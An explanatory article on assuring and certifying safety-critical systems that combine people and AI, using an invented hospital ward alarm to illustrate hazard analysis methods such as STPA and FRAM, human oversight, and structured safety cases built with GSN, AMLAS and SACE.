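# Assuring safety-critical systems of people and AI before organisations adopt them

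## What does it mean to certify a system made of people and AI?

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It covers the analysis, testing and argument that come before an aircraft carries passengers or a reactor starts up. Certification is narrower, being a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements. Both become harder when the system combines artificial intelligence (AI) that has learned its behaviour from data with a person who must decide what to do with the AI's output. Whether anyone is harmed then depends on the software, the person and conditions such as staffing and training, and a certificate for the software covers only part of this.

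### A hospital alarm and the terms it needs

Suppose a hospital buys a software alarm for its general wards. Every fifteen minutes, the software reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results from the electronic record and scores their risk of sudden deterioration from 0 to 100. The score appears on a screen at the nurses' station. The software does not call a doctor. A nurse who sees a high score checks the patient and decides whether to call one. The alarm and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

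The alarm is one part of a socio-technical system, meaning one whose results depend on how people, technology, procedures and organisation interact. The system also includes the nurse, the doctor, the rule about which score warrants a visit, and the manager who sets night staffing levels. It is safety-critical because its failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, adds that the conditions to consider are the worst that could occur in the environment. On the ward, the main hazard is that a patient is deteriorating and nobody who could treat the patient knows it. This description doesn't mention the software, and the ward can reach this state because the score was too low, the nurse was busy in another room, or the doctor did not pick up the phone. Some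 writers place the hazard closer to the machine. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, gives the example of an AI system that misreads a "slow down" traffic sign in fog. The wider description seems better for a system that includes people, because a list of wrong outputs omits cases where the output was right but nobody acted on it.

Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, for instance that each fifteen-minute score uses every blood result already in the record. Validation checks that the system does what its users need under real conditions, which here means that a nurse on a night shift gets a useful warning early enough to act. A system can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements left something out.

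AI developers often use "validation" in yet another sense, to mean tuning a model during its development. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warns against this usage in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft uses the word as the US device regulations of the time did, to mean objective evidence that the requirements "for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". A hospital that reads "validated on 50,000 patients" in a brochure therefore has to ask which meaning the developer intended.

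Assurance covers all of this work and the reporting of it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides it into measuring how a system performs, evaluating the risks, and communicating the result to people who must decide whether to trust it. Certification is part of communicating the result.

### Reliability and safety

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a standard work on system safety, defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. A system can be unsafe even when its parts work as specified. When the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its legs produced spurious signals as they deployed, as the engineers knew they would. The onboard software interpreted the signals as a landing, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines.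 The craft crashed although neither the legs nor the software had failed.

The same thing can happen on the ward. Suppose 20 patients deteriorate suddenly in a month, and the written requirement is that the alarm gives at least 80% of them a high score an hour ahead. The alarm flags 16, so it meets the requirement. It also flags 160 patients who stay well, so only one flag in eleven is correct. The procedure tells nurses to check every flag but sets no time limit. After a few weeks they check flags at the end of a round, and 8 of the 16 patients get a doctor too late. Meanwhile the manager has halved the number of routine observation rounds, expecting the alarm to fill the gap, and nobody finds the 4 unflagged patients in time either. If there were 9 late responses under the old rounds without an alarm, and there are now 12, the ward has become more dangerous even though the alarm meets its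 requirement.

A second hospital has the same product and a poor network. On one shift in ten the laboratory link drops out and the alarm stops working, far more often than its specification allows. When this happens, the screen goes blank and sounds a tone instead of leaving the last score on display, and the nurses switch to hourly rounds until the link returns. The hospital never cut its normal rounds. The system is reasonably safe even though the alarm is unreliable, because the alarm's failures are obvious and the staff have something else to fall back on. Engineers call such a design fail-safe. The drawback is that the nurses have less time for other work.

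Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. But a reliability figure becomes evidence about safety once somebody has worked out which hazard depends on it. For example, the alarm's misses mattered a great deal once the first hospital had cut its rounds, and much less in the second hospital.

People and departments can each do their jobs reliably and still produce an accident together. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. But the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light, and the ballast tanks were full to lower the bow to a ramp built for other ships. In Leveson's account, the people who decided on the ship's design, the harbour and the timetable each acted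 sensibly on what they knew, but none of them saw how their decisions would combine.

One school of organisational research is more hopeful. Its researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and concluded that some organisations run hazardous operations with very few accidents by agreeing on safety as a goal, learning from near misses and building in redundancy. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that those operations are well understood and have plenty of slack, and that safety was almost their whole purpose at the time. In an organisation with other goals, employees can compromise safety while doing their jobs reliably. A hospital falls somewhere between, since patient safety is part of its mission but it also has to fill its beds.

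Habli defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. This is closer to what certifying bodies can judge than a definition of safety as the absence of accidents, which no authority could certify in advance. But somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and to whom, and Habli regards that as a social matter that calculation can't settle.

### Why learned software strains older assurance

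To assure conventional software, engineers write down what it must do, trace each requirement to a feature of the design, and test the result. In the UK nuclear industry, the justification combines evidence that the developer worked to a high standard throughout with an independent examination of the finished system. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, finds that AI creates problems for both.

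The first difficulty is that the model's behaviour comes from data. For the hospital alarm, the developer supplies records of past patients, labelled by whether they deteriorated, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its scores fit the records. In effect the training data are the specification. Adelard points out that this is hard to avoid, because if engineers could state the right answer for every input, they could probably do the job with ordinary software. Since nobody writes a rule such as "if breathing is fast and blood pressure is falling, show 80", a reviewer cannot trace a bad score to a faulty line of code. The developer also cannot repair one error in isolation, since retraining may change every other patient's score.

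Testing does not fill the gap. Twenty measurements with ten possible levels each give 10²⁰ combinations (again an illustrative figure), and a test on 100,000 patients covers almost none of them. Conventional software can also have an enormous number of possible inputs, but its testers concentrate on boundary values and rely on the software behaving predictably between them. Learned models have shown defects far from any boundary, so a correct score for one patient is weak evidence about a slightly different patient. Developers also tend to split a single collection of data into training and test sets, so any flaw in the collection appears in both and the test cannot reveal it.

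The setting can also affect how a model performs. Suppose doctors in the developer's hospitals ordered a lactate test, a blood test for poor circulation, only when they were already worried. The model may have learned to treat the order itself as a sign of danger. In a hospital that orders the test for every new patient, scores would rise across the ward even though the software had not changed. The FDA warns about such spurious patterns, about input data that shift over time without users noticing, and about good average results that hide poor ones for a particular group of patients.

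Adelard concludes that, for all but the simplest applications, an AI component currently cannot match the reliability of conventional software. The surrounding system must therefore either tolerate the component's errors or catch them, and much of that burden falls on the people in the system. Adelard does not take this as a reason to forbid AI, since the benefits may outweigh the remaining risk.

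Putting a person in charge is not enough, because supervision works only if that person can tell when to step in and can do so in time. With the hospital alarm, a nurse who responds to a falsely high score will find a patient who looks well, so the error does little damage. But when the score is falsely low, the nurse has no reason to check the patient.

### Three decisions before use

A product like the alarm passes through up to three decisions before it affects a patient, and each decision-maker knows different things.

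The developer decides to release the product, and knows it better than anyone else will, because the developer has the training records, the discarded versions and the cases the product got wrong in testing. But the developer does not know or control the ward where the product will be used. It may not even control the number of flags, since a hospital can often choose its own alert threshold. In England, the DCB0129 standard requires makers of health software to manage clinical risk during development and to give adopting organisations a safety case report, which sets out the argument and evidence that the product is acceptably safe.

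A regulator may be involved next, depending on what the software does. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation. According to two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a tool that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. If the same tool predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, it comes under full oversight. The reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it, which grows when there is no time to weigh anything else. Software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff counts as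 a device, so the hospital alarm very probably would too. In Great Britain, according to a UK government call for evidence, makers of low-risk devices declare their own conformity, while independent Approved Bodies assess medium- and high-risk devices.

The regulator can demand data that no hospital could obtain, and it sees many similar products. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the intended workflow and for results broken down by sex, age, race and clinical site. But the regulator judges a product for the use its developer describes, and never sees most of the wards where it will be used. Under one common US procedure, the FDA asks whether a device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, which need not contain any AI.

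Last, the adopting organisation decides to switch the alarm on. It knows its own patients, its staffing and what else competes for a nurse's attention. A companion standard, DCB0160, makes English care organisations responsible for assessing clinical risk in their own setting. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that they have a right to the developer's safety case report. They should also put in place any precautions the developer has passed on to them. They usually know far less about the model. Habli notes that organisations deploying general-purpose AI often lack the access to the model and data needed to estimate the likelihood of harm. A hospital also cannot know in advance how its nurses will treat the alarm after six months of false alerts.

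The English arrangement is unusually explicit about dividing the work between developer and adopter, but it still has gaps. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the two standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. All eleven focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 named AI governance among the missing areas.

So no single party sees both the model and the ward in full, and no one in this sequence certifies the ward, with its nurses and its alarm, as a system. The regulator approves the product. The hospital's decision comes closest to covering people and AI together, but the hospital is judging its own arrangements.

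### Three things called "validated"

When someone describes the alarm as validated, the claim may concern any of three things:

- The product. On records from patients like those it will serve, the score separates those who deteriorate from those who do not.
- The joint arrangement of people and product. Nurses who use the alarm on a working ward get doctors to deteriorating patients in time, more often than they did without it. The FDA calls this the performance of the human-AI team, and notes that for some devices it matters more than the model's own results.
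- The assurance method. The technique that someone used to find the hazards, or to test the nurses, does find the problems that would later hurt patients.

The first hospital's alarm would pass as a product but fail as a joint arrangement. The third sense is easier to overlook, because an assessor can follow a method exactly without anyone having shown that the method works. We consider all three senses below. There is already reason for caution about the third, because Adelard lists how far established hazard analysis techniques apply to systems containing any AI as a question for future research.

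## How are hazards found in the way people and AI will work together?

In the first hospital, late responses increased even though the alarm met its requirement and the nurses followed their procedure. Many older hazard analysis techniques would have missed this because they focus on parts that can break. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through the components, ask how each could fail and trace the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, often estimating a probability for each.

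Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, point out that such calculations assume that the parts work independently, that each behaves in the system as it does alone, and that no feedback loops connect them. In the ward example, with the same invented numbers as before, the old rounds were too late for 9 of 20 deteriorating patients, or 45%, and the alarm misses 20%. If help comes late only when the alarm and the rounds both miss a patient, and they do so independently, the ward should expect 20 × 0.20 × 0.45 = 1.8 late responses a month, but it had 12. The calculation leaves out that nurses would put off their checks after weeks of false flags and that the manager would cut the rounds because there was an alarm, neither of which is a component failure.

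In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in a crosswind, touching down so softly that the switches sensing weight on its wheels did not register the landing. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, therefore stayed shut. The pilots expected them to open as usual and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward into an embankment.

Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, argue that machine learning may make failure-based methods even less adequate because it also shifts work between people and machines.

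### The ward as a control problem

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a technique for finding hazards that arise from interactions as well as from failures. It is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents happen when the controls on a system do not keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything breaks. A control can be a mechanical interlock, a staffing rule or a law. A controller, human or machine, acts on a process, gets feedback about it, and decides what to do based on its current picture of the process, which is called a mental model when the controller is a person. A nurse with a wrong mental model of the patient can make a dangerous decision even when all the equipment works.

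Analysts begin with the losses that the people concerned want to prevent. On the ward, the loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm that timely treatment would have prevented. Analysts then list the hazards. One is that a patient is deteriorating and nobody who could treat the patient knows it. Another is that staff are busy with patients who don't need them while others go unobserved. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving components out of it, so analysts consider "the score is too low" later, when they look for causes. They restate each hazard as a constraint, for instance that a doctor must know of any deterioration within 30 minutes.

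The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who can direct what, and what they learn in return.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets the alert threshold, night staffing and frequency of rounds | Monthly count of flags |
| Nurse | Checks and observes the patient, calls the doctor | Alarm score, own observations, what the patient reports |
| Doctor | Examines and treats the patient | Nurse's call, the record, the patient's response |

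The alarm appears under feedback because it gives no commands. An analyst could instead draw it as a controller that directs the nurse. According to Leveson and Thomas, such choices seldom change the result much, since the same problems would turn up in a later step. Drawing the structure can already expose a flaw. Here it shows that the manager controls the threshold and the rounds but never learns how long flagged patients wait.

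In the third step the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four ways.

| Type of unsafe control action | Nurse | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing the action | Does not call a doctor while a patient is deteriorating | Does not add staff when the number of flags doubles |
| Providing it | Calls the only doctor to a stable patient while another is deteriorating | Raises the threshold while rounds are at half their old frequency |
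| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Calls more than 30 minutes after deterioration begins | Cuts rounds before anyone has measured how fast nurses answer flags |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Ends close observation before the patient is stable | Keeps staffing low after winter admissions rise |

Each entry describes the true state of the ward and leaves out what anyone believed about it, because beliefs belong among the causes. Because STPA is a worst-case method, the analyst also may not remove an entry by assuming that somebody will catch the error, as Boeing assumed pilots would in the 737 MAX.

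### From causes to requirements

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, divides the possible explanations into four classes, according to where the control loop goes wrong. For a deteriorating patient who gets no doctor, they might run as follows:

- The nurse has adequate information but does not act on it. The score is 85, but the same patient had false flags on the last three nights and was sitting up and talking an hour ago. An infusion pump and a bed-exit alarm are sounding at the same time, and there are two nurses for 24 patients. The nurse believes this patient is well and goes to the pump first.
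- The information is wrong, late or missing. Nurses enter blood pressure and breathing rate during rounds, so after the manager halves the rounds, the alarm recalculates every fifteen minutes from readings that are up to eight hours old. The score stays at 20 while the patient gets worse, and the nurse takes the low score as reassurance.
- The nurse calls, but the call does not arrive. It goes to the pager of a doctor whose shift has ended.
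- The call arrives but has no effect. The doctor is treating someone else and no rule names a substitute.

The stale readings are easy to overlook. Cutting the rounds removes the nurse's own view of the patient, and it also leaves the alarm that was supposed to replace that view with out-of-date readings. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single factors such as "delayed data" because doing so hides how factors combine.

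Thomas uses the Mars Polar Lander to show the value of writing scenarios down. In one scenario, the computer might shut down the engines in mid-air even though its inputs correctly show that the lander is flying. Once an analyst has written this down, it seems obvious that the software must not allow a shutdown without an active landing signal. The real software lacked this requirement, and a safety assessment that used failure-based methods missed the gap.

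For the alarm, the scenarios lead to four design requirements, again with illustrative numbers:

1. The screen shows the age of the readings behind each score. If blood pressure or breathing rate is more than four hours old, it shows "no current score" instead of a number.
2. If nobody records a bedside check within 15 minutes of a flag, the system alerts the nurse in charge. If a doctor does not acknowledge a call within 5 minutes, it calls a second doctor named on that day's rota.
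3. The manager may not change the threshold, the night staffing or the interval between rounds until a trial on the ward has shown that nurses still reach flagged patients within 15 minutes.
4. Every month the manager receives the time from flag to bedside and from deterioration to treatment, including for patients the alarm never flagged.

An assessor can test each of these and trace it back through a scenario to the loss it should prevent. But these can also create new problems. For example, the escalation rule sends more alerts to the nurse in charge, who may be the person responding to the pump. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems with machine-learning components, therefore has analysts repeat the process after each change to the control structure.

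### Dividing the work

The hospital assigned scanning to software and the decision to a nurse. Engineers call this choice function allocation, and they traditionally made it using a list that Paul Fitts published in 1951. According to the list, people are better at noticing faint signals, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines are better at responding quickly, repeating tasks and doing many things at once.

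Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reviewed later work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*. They find that the list never offered a systematic way to divide work in a complex system, and that AI now matches or exceeds people at some of the tasks the list assigns to them. Many of the methods published after 1983 are still qualitative and descriptive. A fixed division between people and machines also misses the tasks they share. Computerised procedures in a control room, for example, can gather and evaluate information but still need an operator to oversee them. On the ward, handing the scanning to software gave the nurse the new job of judging when the software is wrong.

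One alternative is adaptive automation, where the division of work changes with circumstances. The alarm might page the doctor directly during the evening drug round, when nurses are busiest, and leave the decision to the nurse at other times. This could save critical minutes, but a nurse who is unsure which mode is on may assume that the software has already paged the doctor. Dickerson and colleagues report that the Commission's existing guidance covers some aspects of such systems, including monitoring and failure detection, but not what should trigger a switch or how operators' roles change when it happens.

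### What makes oversight workable

The UK Government Communications guide *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) lists three conditions for effective oversight: relevant expertise, enough time and the authority to challenge the AI. The control loop shows that overseers also need information, and their workload determines whether they have enough time in practice.

Time and workload are the easiest to check beforehand, provided the hospital looks at the worst hour as well as the average. The first hospital's 176 flags a month come to about six a day. At ten minutes per check, that is an hour of nursing time a day, which looks manageable. But if three flags arrive during the drug round, nurses need half an hour for checks when they have no time to spare.

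The nurse needs enough information to disagree with the score, so the screen should show which readings produced it and which are missing. More capable AI does not necessarily make this easier. Stroeve and colleagues cite the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who calls it an irony of AI that more intelligent systems are more obscure, leaving people less able to work out their limits. Authority means that a junior nurse who is worried about a patient with a low score can call a senior doctor at three in the morning, without being blamed if the patient turns out to be fine. As for skill, nurses need to know which kinds of deterioration the alarm tends to miss, and to keep assessing patients without it so that they have their own judgement to compare it with.

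If the hospital can't provide these conditions, the oversight is mostly nominal, and the design should not rely on it. The hospital would then have to change the staffing or the task, or show that patients are safe even when the nurse misses the error.

### Work as people actually do it

STPA's great advantage is that it can start before a system exists, but the analyst may then model the ward as its procedures describe it. Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from ordinary work. The analyst talks to staff and watches them, then describes each activity by six aspects: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what guides it and how much time it has. For "check a flagged patient", the written procedure contains a starting signal and a rule. The analyst learns the rest from staff, including that a nurse can leave the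 bay only once a colleague is free to watch it.

The analyst then asks how each activity varies on a normal day and how the variations might reinforce each other. Nurses save up flags for the end of a round, which is a sensible way to avoid walking the corridor six times. Late laboratory results and long handovers between shifts are routine. Each of these is harmless on most nights, but together they could leave a patient waiting three hours. In FRAM, the analyst does not treat the nurses' shortcut as an error, because people usually rely on such adjustments to get the work done. Banning the shortcut without freeing any time would probably just lead nurses to find another.

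The UK toolkit helps teams find similar gaps across an organisation. Government Communications wrote it while introducing Assist, a generative AI tool for government communicators. It sorts hidden risks into six categories: poor checking of outputs, use for unsuitable tasks, emotional reactions and the signals an organisation sends, disrupted workflow, ethics, and overreliance on technology with a loss of human contact. A mixed team works through prompt questions, ranks the risks it finds, assigns and tests remedies, and keeps reviewing them. For Assist, the team listed more than 100 possible risks and cut them to 33 priorities, which it reviews every fortnight.

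Some of the questions fit the ward well. One is whether assumptions about the tool could create pressure to reduce the team, which is close to what happened when the manager cut the rounds. Another is whether automation will remove the easy tasks and leave people with only demanding ones. The Assist team's method of ranking risks by expected likelihood and severity fits less well. The team admitted that both are hard to anticipate, and Leveson and Thomas have seen projects dismiss hazards early as "marginal" or extremely unlikely even though the hazards had plausible causes. A ward needs a better reason than a workshop's guess to drop a risk from the list, whereas an office can correct a poor draft later.

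### Recent use on AI systems

STPA is becoming more widely used. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2024), has issued guidance on it, and several groups have since applied it to AI.

The most detailed recent case also comes from a hospital. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-armed robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot do this because of the radiation. The team mapped the procedure with radiographers, engineers and patient representatives, then asked what would happen if each step were missing, unprompted, early, late or wrong in content. They used STPA to analyse the interaction between people and the robot.

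Many of the hazards arose without any component failing, from timing mismatches, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state. The team turned them into requirements that depend less on a person's timing or interpretation. This matters because patients encounter the robot only about once every three years and cannot build up experience with it. The robot is still a research prototype, so the study shows that the method produces usable requirements early in development, but not yet whether those requirements prevent harm.

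In industrial safety, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses STPA in designing a tool that helps operators track a hydrogen leak. Other work concerns the most capable general-purpose models. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that each AI in a system might operate exactly as trained and still contribute to a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always match the actual capabilities of the model in use, and that the system must detect any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A hospital could apply the same constraint when a supplier updates its alarm but the nurses' training still describes the old version.

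### Who does the analysis, and when is it finished?

Two analysts can look at the same ward and write different scenarios. Thomas quotes a complaint that writing scenarios "feels ad-hoc" compared with the strict format for unsafe control actions. He responds with the four classes of scenario, which give the analyst a form to fill in and the reviewer a way to spot gaps. Thomas lists 14 applications, from nuclear power to software at Google, and reports that the new process found previously overlooked critical scenarios in every one. He concedes that the new process takes longer to teach.

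The evidence comes from the method's developer, and several of the applications are theses from his university. It also gives some reason to doubt the method, because if each more careful analysis finds something important, the earlier ones were incomplete and the latest may be too.

Combining several people's analyses may help more than a stricter format. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode found that a related method reached high validity when they combined the participants' analyses. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme found STPA the best of four methods, but each method had only one analyst, so it is hard to separate the method's effect from the analyst's. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*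 (2025) uses language models to help produce and trace the paperwork, partly to improve consistency, though a model could consistently leave out the same scenario.

The other objection is that the analysis has no natural end, because an analyst can always add another controller or ask "why?" again. Thomas answers that his four classes of scenario provide exit criteria. Combined with the four types of unsafe action, they make 16 boxes for each control action, so a ward with six control actions has 96 boxes to fill or mark as not applicable. This stopping rule is workable, but it only covers what is in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe action as provably complete, but that completeness does not extend to the circumstances an analyst considers or the people included. An analyst could fill all 96 boxes and still miss the most dangerous night of the month, when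 an agency nurse who has never used the alarm is on shift, because nobody drew that nurse in the diagram.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends working in stages, starting with the worst losses. It cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in online services. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned reliability, so it is only indirect evidence about patient safety, but it suggests that a hospital can learn something useful well before the analysis is complete. The hospital still has to decide when to stop, and it should record which scenarios it left unexamined and who accepted leaving them out.

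## How is a safety case for an AI system built?

A hazard analysis gives the hospital a list of requirements. Someone must then show that the ward meets them, and that meeting them makes it safe enough. Many industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing adopted it after their own disasters. The regulator sets a goal and the company must argue that it has met it, because detailed rules tend to lag behind fast-changing technology.

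### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the alarm flags at least 80% of patients who deteriorate". Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rule that leads from what people know or assume to the claim. The argument is easy to leave out, but a report on 500 patients in one city supports a claim about a ward in another city only if somebody explains why the two groups of patients are alike.

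Context describes the setting and defines the terms, for instance that "patients" means adults on general wards. An assumption is a claim the argument relies on but does not prove, such as that nurses will keep measuring blood pressure as often as they do now.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way to draw a safety argument. Each claim is called a goal and goes in a rectangle. Arrows lead down from the top goal to the smaller goals that support it, and from those to circles that name the evidence. A parallelogram between a goal and its supporting goals states the strategy, which is how the author has split up the claim. Context sits at the side in a box with rounded ends, and assumptions and justifications sit in ovals marked A and J. A small diamond under a goal means that it has no support yet. A small black square marks a point that needs a separate argument for confidence,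 for example about whether the list of hazards is complete. A reviewer can spot a missing piece more easily in a diagram than in a long written argument, though drawing an argument does not make it stronger.

### Six stages for the learned component

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside the model's development. Each stage ends with part of an argument, written in GSN, and together these parts form the case for the component. If a test fails, the team may have to go back and collect more data or rewrite a requirement. The questions in the table apply the stages to the hospital alarm.

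| Stage | What the team produces | What an assessor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, based on descriptions of the system and its setting | Which hazard does a missed patient contribute to, and who else could catch the miss? |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness, and a check that they are the right ones | Does a patient whose screen shows "no current score" count as a miss? |
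| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets and a log of how the team made them | Do the records include night shifts and late blood results? |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Why this alert threshold, and how many false flags did the team accept for it? |
| 5. Verification | Independent results for every safety requirement | Who collected the test data, and how hard did they try to make the alarm fail? |
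| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, results of tests in the full system and arrangements for monitoring | What happens if the hospital's network or rounds differ from those in the log? |

The first two stages turn a concern about harm into a number that a developer can test against. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. The team asks how many missed signs would be acceptable compared with a careful driver, how fast the car may be going and how well it brakes on a bad road. From the answers, it derives a requirement that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of video frames when the car is within 80 metres. It then translates this requirement into a score of at least 0.90 on a standard measure for object detectors, which the detector must also reach in rain,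 fog and glare. The measure combines missed signs, false detections and misplaced signs into one figure, so a detector could score 0.90 without meeting the original requirements. The team therefore has to show that the detector meets each of them.

The data must be relevant to the setting, complete across the conditions that matter, accurately labelled and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that was meant for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training records came from men. The team makes separate data sets for development, for its own tests and for verification. The people who collect the verification set look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They hide the set from the developers, who might otherwise fix the individual cases without fixing the underlying weakness. A separate verification set partly answers Adelard's complaint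 that a flaw in a single collection of data carries over into the test set, provided the verification team uses new sources.

During the learning stage, a team can design the training to reduce a known hazard. Habli and colleagues describe a system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians made such changes in 3% of the same cases. The team added a penalty for large changes and gave the model information about how the dose was changing, and the figure fell to 8%. This is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so an assessor would want to know what safeguards catch the remaining large changes.

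Verification can include mathematical proof as well as testing, for example a proof that small changes in the input never change the output. The usefulness of such a proof depends on how large a change it covers. For the alarm, it would have to cover changes at least as large as the usual error of a blood-pressure cuff.

Problems found during deployment can send a team back to the first stage. One team applied AMLAS to a decision-support tool for prostate cancer and found a hazard that nobody had listed during design. The tool correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. Paterson and colleagues report that such problems led the team to re-examine its hazard analysis.

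AMLAS mainly suits models trained once on labelled examples. The sepsis team used it for a model that learns by trial and reward, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) finds that AMLAS does not directly fit such models and offers an adapted version.

In AMLAS, the adopting organisation mostly supplies information. A hospital, for example, describes the ward and how closely a clinician checks the output, and the team should allow for automation bias when it decides how much to demand of the model. But the argument for the component rests on the explicit assumption that somebody else has identified the right safety requirements for the whole system.

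### A small safety case for the alarm

The hospital's own case therefore has to start with a claim about the whole ward. Before the first hospital introduced the alarm, 9 of every 20 deteriorating patients got help too late. Suppose the hospital will accept the alarm if that share does not rise. Let *s* be the share of deteriorating patients whom the alarm flags at least an hour ahead, and *r* the share of those flagged patients who get a doctor in time. Even if the rounds help none of the patients the alarm misses, the share who get help too late is at most 1 − *s* × *r*. To keep this at or below 9 in 20, *s* × *r* must be at least 0.55. If the alarm flags 16 of every 20 patients, or 80%, nurses must get a doctor in time to at least 11 of those 16. Unlike the earlier, mistaken fault calculation, this one does not assume that the alarm and the nurses fail independently, because *r* is measured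 only among flagged patients.

All the entries below are illustrative.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | With the alarm in use, the general wards are acceptably safe for patients who deteriorate suddenly. |
| Context | Adult wards with two nurses for 24 patients at night. "Acceptably safe" means at most 9 late responses per 20 deteriorations. |
| Assumption | Nurses keep up the old rounds, so the alarm's readings stay fresh. |
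| Strategy | Split the late responses into patients the alarm misses and patients it flags. |
| Safety requirement on the alarm | It flags at least 80% of deteriorating patients an hour or more ahead. |
| Data claim, supporting the requirement | The records used to build and test the alarm resemble this hospital's patients, including those with late or missing readings. Evidence: a comparison with two years of the hospital's own admissions. |
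| Verification claim, supporting the requirement | The alarm meets the 80% target on records its developers never saw. Evidence: an independent test in which it flagged 425 of 500 patients. |
| Claim about the nurses | At least 11 in 16 flagged patients get a doctor in time. Evidence: none yet. |

In GSN, the claim about the nurses would have a diamond beneath it. Component tests cannot remove the diamond because they replay stored records with no nurse present, so the hospital has to watch nurses using the alarm. The gap matters because in the first hospital only half of the flagged patients got a doctor in time. At that rate, even a perfect alarm would leave 10 of 20 responses late, one more than before.

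The two halves of the case also affect each other. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold, so that the alarm catches 90% of deteriorating patients but produces twice as many false flags. The component now looks better on the safety requirement, but if the extra flags slow the nurses so that only half of the flagged patients get a doctor in time, the ward has 11 late responses. An assessor should therefore check that the nurses used the same version and threshold as the verification test. A fuller case would also limit false flags.

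### From the component to the ward

SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) is the companion method for a whole system. The current version comes from Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. They wrote it for systems that can take decisions free from direct human control, which the alarm does not, but its eight stages translate fairly well:

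1. **Operating context.** Define where the alarm works and what it does there: adult wards, at all hours, with readings entered by nurses.
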